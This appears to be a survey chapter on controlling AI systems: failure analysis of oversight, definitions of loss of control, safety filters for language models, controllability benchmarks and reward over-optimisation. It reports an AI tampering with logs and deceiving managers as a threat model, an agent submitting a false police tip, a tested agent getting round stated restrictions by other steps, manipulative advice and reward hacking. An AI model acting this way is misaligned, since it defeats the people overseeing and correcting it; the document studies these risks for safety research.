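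Carlucci and colleagues then used STPA to examine how the controls could fail. In one case, the safety team orders an agent to stop only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the danger in time but needed approval, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. Both delays are part of the design, so replacing a faulty component would not help.

Controls that work at first can also weaken during normal operation. Staff grant exceptions to rules and remove alarms that have never detected a problem, while the same number of reviewers check a growing volume of code. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them reduce safety. Leveson found the same pattern in the years before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, where managers under financial pressure cut staff, postponed maintenance and shut off the refrigeration.

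An AI agent adds problems of its own. Upgrading the agent can change its behaviour overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old version. Human reviewers may read the agent's explanation before its code, which makes them more likely to confirm its intent than to judge the code independently. As the agent writes more of the company's software and tests, its past work becomes the standard for judging its later work.

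These are hypotheses about how controls could fail, because Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company. They acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn the system differently, and that they used language models to suggest many of the scenarios. They recommend that companies regularly give auditors figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions, and the volume of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. These figures could show whether the predicted decline is happening.

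The part of their study on gradual decline assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls. *Engineering a Safer World*, an online essay named after a textbook by Leveson, considers what happens if the AI does so. Unlike a chemical reactor, a capable AI could in principle act on any level of the control structure above it. It could tamper with the logs its developer relies on, deceive managers or influence public debate about the law. Weakening one check makes it easier to weaken the next, so the essay describes loss of control as a process that can reinforce itself. Some checks could also weaken without the AI intending it. If AI takes over more of a company's research, for example, fewer employees will be in a position to notice and report wrongdoing.

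### Oversight, control and delay

Laws often require "human oversight" of AI without defining it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. The paper defines control as operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures, and oversight as either policy and governance or a review of what has already happened. Oversight can detect failures, repair their effects or create incentives to avoid them, but it can prevent a failure only by leading to some form of control. For example, testers who find a dangerous ability before release are doing oversight, and their work prevents harm only if somebody fixes or withholds the model.

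The boundary between oversight and control depends on what counts as the system. An inspector at the end of a production line oversees the machines, but is also part of the whole factory's control system. Manheim and Homewood accept this, and ask companies to state which arrangement they have and how it is meant to work.

A person in the loop does not guarantee control or oversight. If an employee's job is to approve whatever the computer has decided, the process is effectively automatic. Some systems, such as a fuel injector pump, also run too fast for human judgment. Engineers control the pump by setting strict limits in advance, which works because they can describe every relevant situation. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can yet do this for a general-purpose AI whose context and range of action keep changing.

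Incident reporting is oversight in this sense, but with much longer delays than technical monitoring. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

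The table shows how many actions an agent could take during each of these delays at one action a minute, a rate chosen for illustration. It also includes the 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues questioned.

| Delay | Length | Actions at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | 30 minutes | 30 |
| New York's deadline | 72 hours | 4,320 |
| California's deadline | 15 days | 21,600 |
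| The false police tip | About 60 days | About 86,400 |

As with Wiener's bottle factory, the possible damage grows with the speed of the machine and the delay. A legal deadline may cover only part of the delay. If it starts when a company discovers an incident, it does not speed up the discovery. A single false tip might not count as a critical safety incident. Reports that arrive after days or weeks can still help a public authority improve its rules, but they cannot stop an agent that is already acting.

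Anthropic's response shows how oversight can lead to control. In its October 2026 account of this and similar incidents, the company said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Without that access, an agent can't submit a false tip, even if people are slow to read the logs.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from what people want to achieve, whereas the studies above mostly treat loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reach them reliably. The result must be neither inevitable nor mere luck, so nobody controls the sunrise, and a lottery winner did not control the win.

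Whoever sets the goal may be a person, a company, a country or a looser group such as a research community. Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements. A scientific journal that wants to publish sound research can illustrate them:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** The editors must be able to decide what the journal is for, and change their plans if a goal becomes unattainable.
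- **A working control loop.** Reviewers must be able to detect errors, and editors must be able to decide what to do and reject bad papers.
- **Requisite variety.** The journal must have enough capacity for the number and range of papers it receives. Chin and colleagues count only capacity that people actually use, so an expert who never has time to review adds nothing.
- **Aligned goals.** The goals of reviewers and staff must be compatible with the journal's where their work overlaps. A reviewer's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant, but a wish to block a rival's paper is not.

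The last two requirements can conflict. Strict rules keep reviewers in line with the journal's aims but make them less able to handle an unusual paper. An organisation may therefore have to loosen its hold on details to keep control of the result.

Suppose a journal receives 200 papers a month and can review 250 properly. People then use AI to produce fake papers, and submissions rise to 600 a month. The editors must reject papers unread, publish some without proper review or let a backlog grow by 350 papers a month. They lose control of the journal's quality without any AI taking control of it, and the AI systems need not have goals or disobey anyone. Chin and colleagues mention journals swamped in this way and courts receiving large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence.

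AI can undermine the other requirements too. People who rely on AI for decisions may lose the skill to make them. A company may dismiss staff because it wrongly believes AI can replace them. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far short of superintelligence can already cause some loss of control.

The definition is useful because controlling an AI and controlling what matters to people are different things. The journal's editors could fully control their own AI software and still be overwhelmed. Conversely, people might reliably get food, justice and good research without directing every AI involved.

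But a definition this broad covers losses of very different severity. The editors can raise fees, limit submissions or find more reviewers, while an AI that nobody can stop may leave no such options. Chin and colleagues distinguish these losses by who has lost control and at what level. That helps describe a case, but it doesn't determine whether the loss is reversible, which matters most when deciding what to prevent first.

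### Can anyone control a society, and should people control AI?

Some social theorists doubt that control is possible in politics or public life. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that social systems continually reproduce themselves according to their own logic, and that an outsider can disturb such a system but not dictate how it responds. On this view, a law is just another event that companies, voters and officials respond to in their own ways. Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement", which means watching how a system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic.

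Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. A delivery company leaves the steering to its drivers, but it sets routes, offers bonuses and observes the results, and the parcels usually arrive. They argue that anyone whose interventions reliably lead towards the intended result is in control, though imperfectly. They keep the word "control" because it distinguishes those who can steer a system towards their goals from those who cannot.

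The reply is persuasive about the word "control", since Leveson's method does not assume that people obey, and a thermostat controls a room's temperature without giving instructions. But Watson and Brezovec's objection still matters wherever the result of a control action is unreliable. The same rule might make one AI company more careful and lead another to hide its incidents. An arrow from "public authority" to "company" in a diagram is therefore a hypothesis, and someone has to check what the company does when the authority acts. The inspections at Moerdijk were represented by an arrow of this kind, but the company was still not following its own safety system.

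Nyholm (2022) questions whether control is always good. Control over oneself is usually good, but control over others can be wrong, as in slavery. Nyholm adds that control can be direct or indirect and more or less robust, so some forms of control over AI might be undesirable. Vacek (2023) answers that people should have limited but considerable control over AI.

Nyholm's comparison is strongest if an AI system has interests that control could harm, which was also the gap in Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Even then, preventing harm to others does not require complete domination, because, as *Engineering a Safer World* points out, a safety controller only needs to apply enough constraints to maintain safety. That is compatible with Vacek's position, but it leaves open how tight the constraints on a highly capable AI would have to be. Chin and colleagues avoid part of the problem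 because their definition does not require people to control AI systems, provided that people can still set and reach their own goals.

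## 2014–2026: safety filters, from robots to language models

A safety filter lets a system act freely until an action would make a forbidden state unavoidable, and then changes the action only as much as safety requires. Engineers first built such filters for aircraft, robots and cars, whose movements follow known equations. Researchers have recently begun to adapt them to language models, although they have no such equations for a model's effects on people.

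### The last moment to brake

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, which is 40 metres at its present speed. If the lorry is 30 metres away, the car is already in this set, because the driver cannot prevent a collision even though it has not happened yet.

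It does this by giving each state a value, which is the closest the system will come to failure if it does everything possible to stay away from it. For the car, the best policy is to brake fully, so

V = distance − v²/10

If the lorry is 100 metres away, V is 60, because a car that braked at once would stop 60 metres short. At 30 metres, V is −10. The states where V is zero or more form the safe set, and from each of them some action leads to another state in the set.

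Such a short formula is rare. Usually a computer has to divide the possible states into a grid and work backwards from the failures. With 100 values for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes newer methods that approximate the value with neural networks. These can handle more quantities, but errors in the approximation weaken the guarantee.

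A control barrier function, h, is a simpler tool. It is positive where the system is safe, and the filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. If h starts positive, it can never become negative, because each value is at least a fixed fraction of the one before. The designer has to find a function for which some available action satisfies the rule in every safe state. Distance alone won't do, since a fast car close to the lorry can't satisfy the rule even with full braking. Distance minus stopping distance works, so V can serve as h. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied barrier functions to adaptive cruise control in 2014.

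In the table, the driver never brakes, and once a second the filter applies the gentlest braking that satisfies the rule.

| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1: distance (m) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 22.5 |
| γ = 1: speed (m/s) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| γ = 1: h | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.2: distance (m) | 100 | 81 | 64 | 49 | 37 |
| γ = 0.2: speed (m/s) | 20 | 18.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
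| γ = 0.2: h | 60 | 48 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 24.6 |

With γ = 1, the filter does nothing for three seconds and then brakes fully, and the car stops just as it reaches the lorry. With γ = 0.2, h can fall by at most a fifth of its value each second, so the filter starts braking gently at once. With γ = 0, h cannot fall at all, so the filter brakes fully from the start and the car stops 60 metres short of the lorry, which is safe but of little use to the driver.

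### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on four things the designer has to supply. The last column shows what happens to the car with γ = 1 if one of them is wrong.

| Requirement | In the example | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Distance and speed | If the sensor overstates the distance by 10 metres, the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s |
| A model of the dynamics | Brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s every second | If a wet road reduces this to 4, the car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s |
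| A limit on disturbances | Nothing else enters the road | If a van pulls out and stops 25 metres ahead while the car is doing 20 m/s, the car hits it at about 12 m/s |
| A definition of failure | Hitting something in front | If hard braking causes a crash from behind, the filter has still met its guarantee |

The filter with γ = 0.2 works better on the wet road, because it never requires more than about 2.5 m/s of braking per second. A cautious filter can therefore tolerate some errors in its model, but it makes the journey slower.

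Engineers can supply all four when a language model sends commands to a machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a filter that checks each command before the machine carries it out. The guarantee applies to the machine's physical state, such as a robot's position, and the filter works without information about how the language model produced the command. Supplying all four is much harder when the possible harm comes from the text itself.

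### A conversation as the plant

Bajcsy and Fisac proposed treating the conversation between a person and an AI as the system to be controlled. In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot suggests microwaving the corn in a bowl. The advice is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A filter that looked ahead would make the chatbot specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child chose one.

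The state of this system has three parts: the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal representation of the conversation. The AI acts by choosing what to write next. The filter can't control the person, so it treats the person's replies and actions as a disturbance. The designer lists the actions the person might plausibly take, and the filter has to keep the conversation safe whichever of them occurs. If the list includes using a metal bowl in the microwave, the filter must add a warning. If it also includes ignoring the warning, perhaps no advice about microwaves is safe. The designer therefore has to choose between a long list, which makes the AI overcautious, and a short one, which leaves out things people really do.

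The proposed filter consists of a fallback policy whose only objective is safety, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a given action, and a rule for switching to the fallback. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the conversation never enters the failure set if the monitor predicts correctly, the person stays within the assumed limits, and the conversation starts in a state where the fallback works. The theorem holds for any AI model inside the filter, just as the braking filter works with any driver.

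The theorem's weak point is its definition of failure. The AI can't observe the person's mind or most of the outside world, so the theorem covers only states that the AI assesses as failures. Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot might write a racist remark without detecting the hurt it causes. Such a conversation would still satisfy the theorem. They suggest that definitions of failure could come from rules set by designers, common sense already in the model, user feedback, and needs that the AI infers from a user's behaviour. When they informally tested GPT-4 on a version of the popcorn conversation, it recognised that the user might have been harmed.

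Bajcsy and Fisac argue that such filters will improve as AI models become more capable. This is plausible for hazards like the metal bowl, which a better-informed model is more likely to predict. But the filter then depends on the judgment of the AI it is meant to constrain. They expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out rare disasters.

### Filters that screen words

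In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) applied a barrier function directly to a language model's output. They compared generating text to driving a car, with undesirable text as the obstacle. They tested the method more fully in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025).

The plant was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the state was the text so far. The sensor was a second, smaller language model that gave the text negative, neutral and positive scores. The barrier function h was the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The actuator removed tokens from the list of candidates before Llama picked one.

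Suppose h is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, so the text must score at least 0.4 after the next token. Three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and would bring h to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6 respectively. The filter removes the 50% candidate and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change in the probabilities that always satisfies the rule, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

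They tested it on 50 five-token openings taken from Reddit posts that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way. GPT-5-mini rated each text from 0 to 1 for positivity and naturalness. The table gives the averages, with γ defined as in the braking example.

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Positivity | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
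| γ = 1 | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.6 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.2 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| γ = 0 | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

The filter guarantees that its own sentiment model will score the text as positive. Yet GPT-5-mini gave the filtered texts an average score below 0.4 in every row except the strictest. The main objection to safety filters for text is that they use a learned model to define failure, so the guarantee is only as good as that model. An engineer can check a car's distance sensor with a tape measure, but has no such direct check for a positivity score.

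Strictly enforcing an imperfect measure also has side effects. With γ = 0, the score is not allowed to fall, and in one sample the filter met this condition with a string of cheerful hashtags. Training a model on human ratings can go wrong in a similar way.

The barrier function added little. With γ = 1, the filter is a blocklist that rejects any token that would make the score negative. In the 2024 test, which used 100 samples of a single opening, barrier filters rejected 138 to 162 tokens per text, while the blocklist rejected 210. In the 2025 test, filters with γ between 0 and 1 rejected 299 to 575, compared with 368 for the blocklist, and received about the same positivity ratings.

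Judging one token at a time can also block a sentence that starts badly and ends well, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that judges three tokens at once. When it had to find only two acceptable candidates at each step, it produced no non-positive texts, compared with 30% for a method that picked the better of two candidates. With five candidates, neither method produced any. *RBCBF* can also go back and rewrite earlier tokens. It treats a harmful ending as the result of risk that built up over those tokens, and uses this to choose where to step in.

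Unlike a speeding car, a language model that only writes text has a safe fallback, because it can stop at any point. Reachability analysis therefore adds little until the text affects something that keeps moving after the model stops.

### Steering back to safety instead of refusing

Most guardrails for AI systems classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusing can cause an accident if the AI is steering a car. They built a guardrail called ReGuard, which predicts whether an action will make failure unavoidable and, if so, replaces it with a safer one.

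One test case is a shopping agent that has to get a cart under a $50 budget but can remove only a limited number of items before checkout. Suppose, for illustration, that the cart holds items costing $30, $25, $20, $15 and $5, and the agent can remove two. Removing the two most expensive leaves $40. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the total falls from $95 to $90, which looks like progress. But even removing the $30 item next would leave $60, so the agent can no longer meet the budget. A guardrail that evaluates each step by its immediate effect will miss this.

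ReGuard is a very small language model, a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained by reinforcement learning in simulators that report actual collisions and cart totals. The table describes the three tests.

| | Driving | Shopping | Advising a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | A simulated car among obstacles | A simulated shopping site | The simulated car with a simulated driver |
| State | The car's position and heading | The contents of the cart | The car's position and heading, and the driver's intentions |
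| Sensor | A description of the scene in words | The text of the web page | A description of the scene in words |
| Actuator | Steering left, right or straight on | Removing items | A sentence of advice |
| Baseline | A model trained on another language model's judgments of safety | The same small model before training | The driver without advice |
| Baseline's success rate | 44.4% | 62.5% | 44.9% |
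| ReGuard's success rate | 77.3% | 87.5% | 64.2% |

The driving test also measured how much a poor judge reduced the baseline's success rate. The rate was 81.9% when the baseline learned from a judge with full information about the simulated world, and 44.4% when it learned from a language model's judgments.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a refusing guardrail, which stopped the car when it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. It got no more cars to their destination than the unprotected models did. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the guardrail predicted only one step ahead and detected danger too late for the car to recover.

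ReGuard is still far from guaranteeing safety. It failed in 18.8% of the driving runs, and its monitor caught only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. This violates the theorem's condition that the monitor predicts correctly. The shopping test used only eight carts. Successes rose from five to seven, and GPT-4o also achieved seven without any special training.

In the advice test, the researchers gave ReGuard the direction the driver should steer, so its only task was to persuade the driver. With a simulated driver who listened only to urgent advice, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. In one run, ReGuard's advice stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that people could misuse such methods to build AI systems that manipulate their users.

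These experiments largely avoid the problem of the learned judge, since the simulator directly records a collision or an overspent budget. But they need a reliable simulator, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is lacking in many areas. For example, nobody can reliably simulate how months of conversation affect someone's mental health.

### Controlling a model's internal activations

Besides changing prompts or filtering outputs, a controller can act on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain why control theory might apply to activations. In many networks, each layer adds a change to the previous layer's numbers, much as a computer simulates a moving object by repeatedly adding small changes to its position. The layers can therefore be treated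 as steps in time. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead follows the activations from one generated token to the next and uses barrier functions to keep them in a safe region.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling the first token alone is enough. The controller changes the numbers that represent this token, and the effect spreads to the last token, where a classifier measures toxicity. The effect is indirect, much as a brake pedal changes a car's distance from an obstacle by changing its speed. The proof works for any score that meets some mild conditions, so the controller would enforce a badly chosen score just as reliably as a good one.

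A filter of this kind can let the text come very close to the limit, like the car that stops just as it reaches the lorry. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep it at least a distance ε away by adding a penalty, which in one version is

penalty = log(h / (h − ε))

If ε is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.1 when h is 1, 0.7 when h is 0.2 and 2.4 when h is 0.11, and it grows without bound as h approaches 0.1. The filter changes the first token only as much as it must to limit the penalty. Singh and colleagues prove that h then never falls below the lower of its starting value and a chosen clearance level. In simulations on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, this filter stayed further from the limit than an ordinary barrier filter.

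The margin also helps with one kind of classifier error. The mathematics requires a smooth classifier, so the filter may have to use a smooth approximation of the real one. If the two never differ by more than 0.03 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 on the approximation, the margin on the real classifier is still at least 0.07. This doesn't cover the difference between a toxicity score and actual harm, which has no known limit.

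Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to an idealised model and its score, not to a deployed language model. The idealised model has a continuous range of layers and does not choose tokens at random. The controller can also change the first token by any amount, which is like giving the car unlimited braking power so that it could stop at any distance from the lorry. In a real language model, a very large change to the first token would probably ruin the text.

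### Perrier's case for formal control theory

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to all alignment research. Perrier writes that much of the existing evidence consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise. Researchers also lack a standard way to describe where in an AI system a safeguard acts and how it affects other safeguards. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers to address this second problem.

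| Layer | Examples of control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Limiting or scheduling computing power |
| 2. System software | Isolating a program from the rest of the computer |
| 3. AI framework | Setting how fast the model learns |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing parts of the network |
| 5. Training process | Choosing the training data |
| 6. Behaviour | Testing outputs against set limits |
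| 7. Internal workings | Changing the model's activations |
| 8. Safety and alignment | Modelling human preferences |
| 9. Groups of AI systems | Designing incentives and rules for communication |
| 10. Society | Regulation and impact assessments |

The layers affect one another. Badly chosen training data in layer 5 can defeat an output filter in layer 6, and harm that people discover in layer 10 may require changes to the training data. The stack is a useful checklist of places to intervene, but unlike the diagrams in Leveson's method, it is organised by technology, so it doesn't show who is responsible for each control.

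To show what formal control theory could add, Perrier links layers 5 and 6 in a toy model:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the training update, y is a safety score such as toxicity, and c is a fixed list of how much each weight contributes to the score. For linear systems like this, engineers can calculate the best controller exactly. One part of the controller estimates the weights from the scores, and another computes the update.

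The model assumes the developer knows c. Suppose there is only one weight, and the developer believes c is 2. A score of 5 then implies a weight of 2.5, and lowering the weight by 2 should bring the score down to 1. But if c is actually −2, the weight is −2.5, and the same update changes it to −4.5 and raises the score to 9. A real language model has no fixed c, because the effect of each weight depends on the other weights and on the prompt.

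The toy model also estimates the weights as if they were hidden, though a developer can read every one of them, and it takes as given things that developers don't know. If there were more than one weight, the model couldn't recover them from a single score. If c is 1 for each of two weights, a score of 5 could mean weights of 2 and 3 or of 4 and 1. Later scores don't distinguish the two pairs, because any update changes both by the same amount, so their scores stay equal. In control theory terms, the weights are not observable. The part of the controller that handles training also aims at a target set of weights, but a developer who had those weights could install them directly.

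Perrier chose the simplest possible case and does not present it as realistic. Perrier answers the objection that language models are too complex for such methods by arguing that robust and stochastic control were designed for uncertain systems and can provide useful limits even from rough models. This is true of many machines, but robust control needs a limit on how wrong the model might be, such as the weakest braking to expect on a wet road. Nobody has a comparable figure for how a language model will respond to unfamiliar prompts. Perrier lists developing faithful and tractable models of AI agents as future work, and the case for formal control theory largely depends on whether researchers can produce them.

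### Testing whether an agent yields to control

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test controllability separately from alignment. They call an AI system controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it is running, and it works normally when they don't intervene. This differs from the control-theory sense of being able to bring a system to any state. An agent might behave well on average and still carry on when someone tries to stop it.

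Li and colleagues' benchmark, ControlBench, contains 900 high-risk tasks for AI agents, each with a restriction that should prevent the agent from completing some part of it. They tested an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through software called OpenClaw. It continued towards the forbidden result in 63% of cases, and two kinds of added safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. The agent often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal by other steps, so testing only its replies would have overstated how controllable it was.

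The failure rate does not represent ordinary use, because Li and colleagues built the tasks with techniques for getting around safeguards and selected them for high risk. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's best model. A more basic limitation is that the agent received the restrictions as text in the task description, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent follows instructions under pressure, which is hard to separate from alignment.

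Li and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement, though not a complete design, in which every action the agent tries to take passes through a separate layer that can block it. This layer would act as a safety filter without relying on the agent's cooperation. A designer can define exactly what would violate a rule such as "never delete the backups" and check each command against that definition, but to enforce "do nothing harmful", the layer would again need a learned model to judge what counts as harm.

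## 2017–2026: human feedback as a control signal, and how it goes wrong

Whereas a safety filter uses a learned judge to block or change an output, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses one to change the language model itself, so the model learns the judge's mistakes.

### The training loop

In control theory terms, the language model is the plant, the reward model is the sensor and the training update is the actuator. As with cruise control, the correction depends only on the measured result, so it works even if nobody can explain how the model produced an answer.

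Developers have to train the sensor, however, by fitting scores to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard formula is

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. If A scores 2 points more, it predicts 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to every score would not change the predictions. No score means "good enough", and training pushes the score up wherever it starts. By contrast, a thermostat set to 20°C stops heating when the room reaches that temperature.

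A reward model can become less accurate as it is used to train a language model, whereas a thermometer stays accurate while the heater runs. The reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those that people compared, and training moves the language model towards different ones. In control terms, the actuator (training) can push the plant (the language model) out of the range for which the sensor (the reward model) was calibrated.

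Training also changes the plant instead of steering it. A language model keeps its new weights after the developer disconnects the reward model, whereas a room cools when the heater goes off. Those weights also affect answers to prompts that nobody scored. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training a neural network as an open-loop control problem, in which the controller gets no feedback while the system runs. The weights are the control inputs, and the designer fixes them in advance.

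After release, the training loop is usually open too, so correction depends on slower means such as monitoring. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped compared with testing before it.

### Optimising against a flawed sensor

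In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers push a reward model's score too high. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

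The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far this moves the answers from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. An answer that outscores a fraction F of the original model's answers becomes n·Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average of ln F over the selected answers is −1/n, so

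KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely follows

true reward = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast the reward rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, so the true reward peaks there at α²/4β. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration. Rewards are in standard deviations above the original model's average.

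| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four. The score from the small reward model, which serves as the sensor, keeps rising, so to a developer who watches only that score, the answers seem to keep improving.

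Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

Random error in the sensor can't explain the fall. Suppose the measured score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. The expected true reward is then 2 for an answer that scores 4, and 3 for one that scores 6. These scores overstate the true reward, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

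Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, however long they already are. Optimisation then lengthens answers beyond the point where extra length helps.

A larger reward model reduced β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the true reward peaked. Developers often add a penalty for divergence, but in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping early. The model went less far along the curve, and the curve was no higher.

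Fresh feedback during training should raise the final reward. Suppose developers divide the training into k rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each. If every round covers a distance of d/k and follows the same law from its own starting point, the final reward is βd·ln k higher than with a single round. With β = 0.25, d = 2 and four rounds, the gain is about 0.69. In control terms, retraining the reward model recalibrates the sensor after the plant has moved. Gao and colleagues didn't test this formula, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the gain would grow without limit.

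Gao and colleagues' experiments also leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. That error came from the raters' choices, so a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would have repeated it. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the law may not hold for models that can.

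### How much feedback a given amount of optimisation needs

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

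Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. On average, the best of m random draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. So even someone who used the comparisons perfectly could gain no more than about

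σ√(2 ln 2M)

A divergence of K imposes a similar limit, σ√(2K), and the lower of the two applies. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 500 times as many (300,000) raise that limit by only 37%, to 5.2. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted divergence in line with the logarithm of M, because permitting less wastes feedback and permitting more risks over-optimisation.

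They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M, as predicted. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, though, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well.

In the proof, the ideal reward model gives each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons. An answer that nobody compared gets an average score, so optimising harder eventually stops helping but does no harm. This suggests that the fall Gao and colleagues measured comes from reward models that are overconfident about unfamiliar answers, and that a shortage of comparisons alone would only make the curve level off.

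### Loops that form after release

A released model can become part of a new feedback loop even if its weights never change. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the hypothetical example of a platform that uses AI to maximise engagement, where the AI learns to favour whatever keeps people scrolling, such as politically polarising posts. Suppose the AI also writes posts, using the most popular recent ones as examples. Angry posts attract angry replies, so its next examples are angrier than the last. This is positive feedback through the platform, and a test on one fixed set of posts wouldn't detect it.

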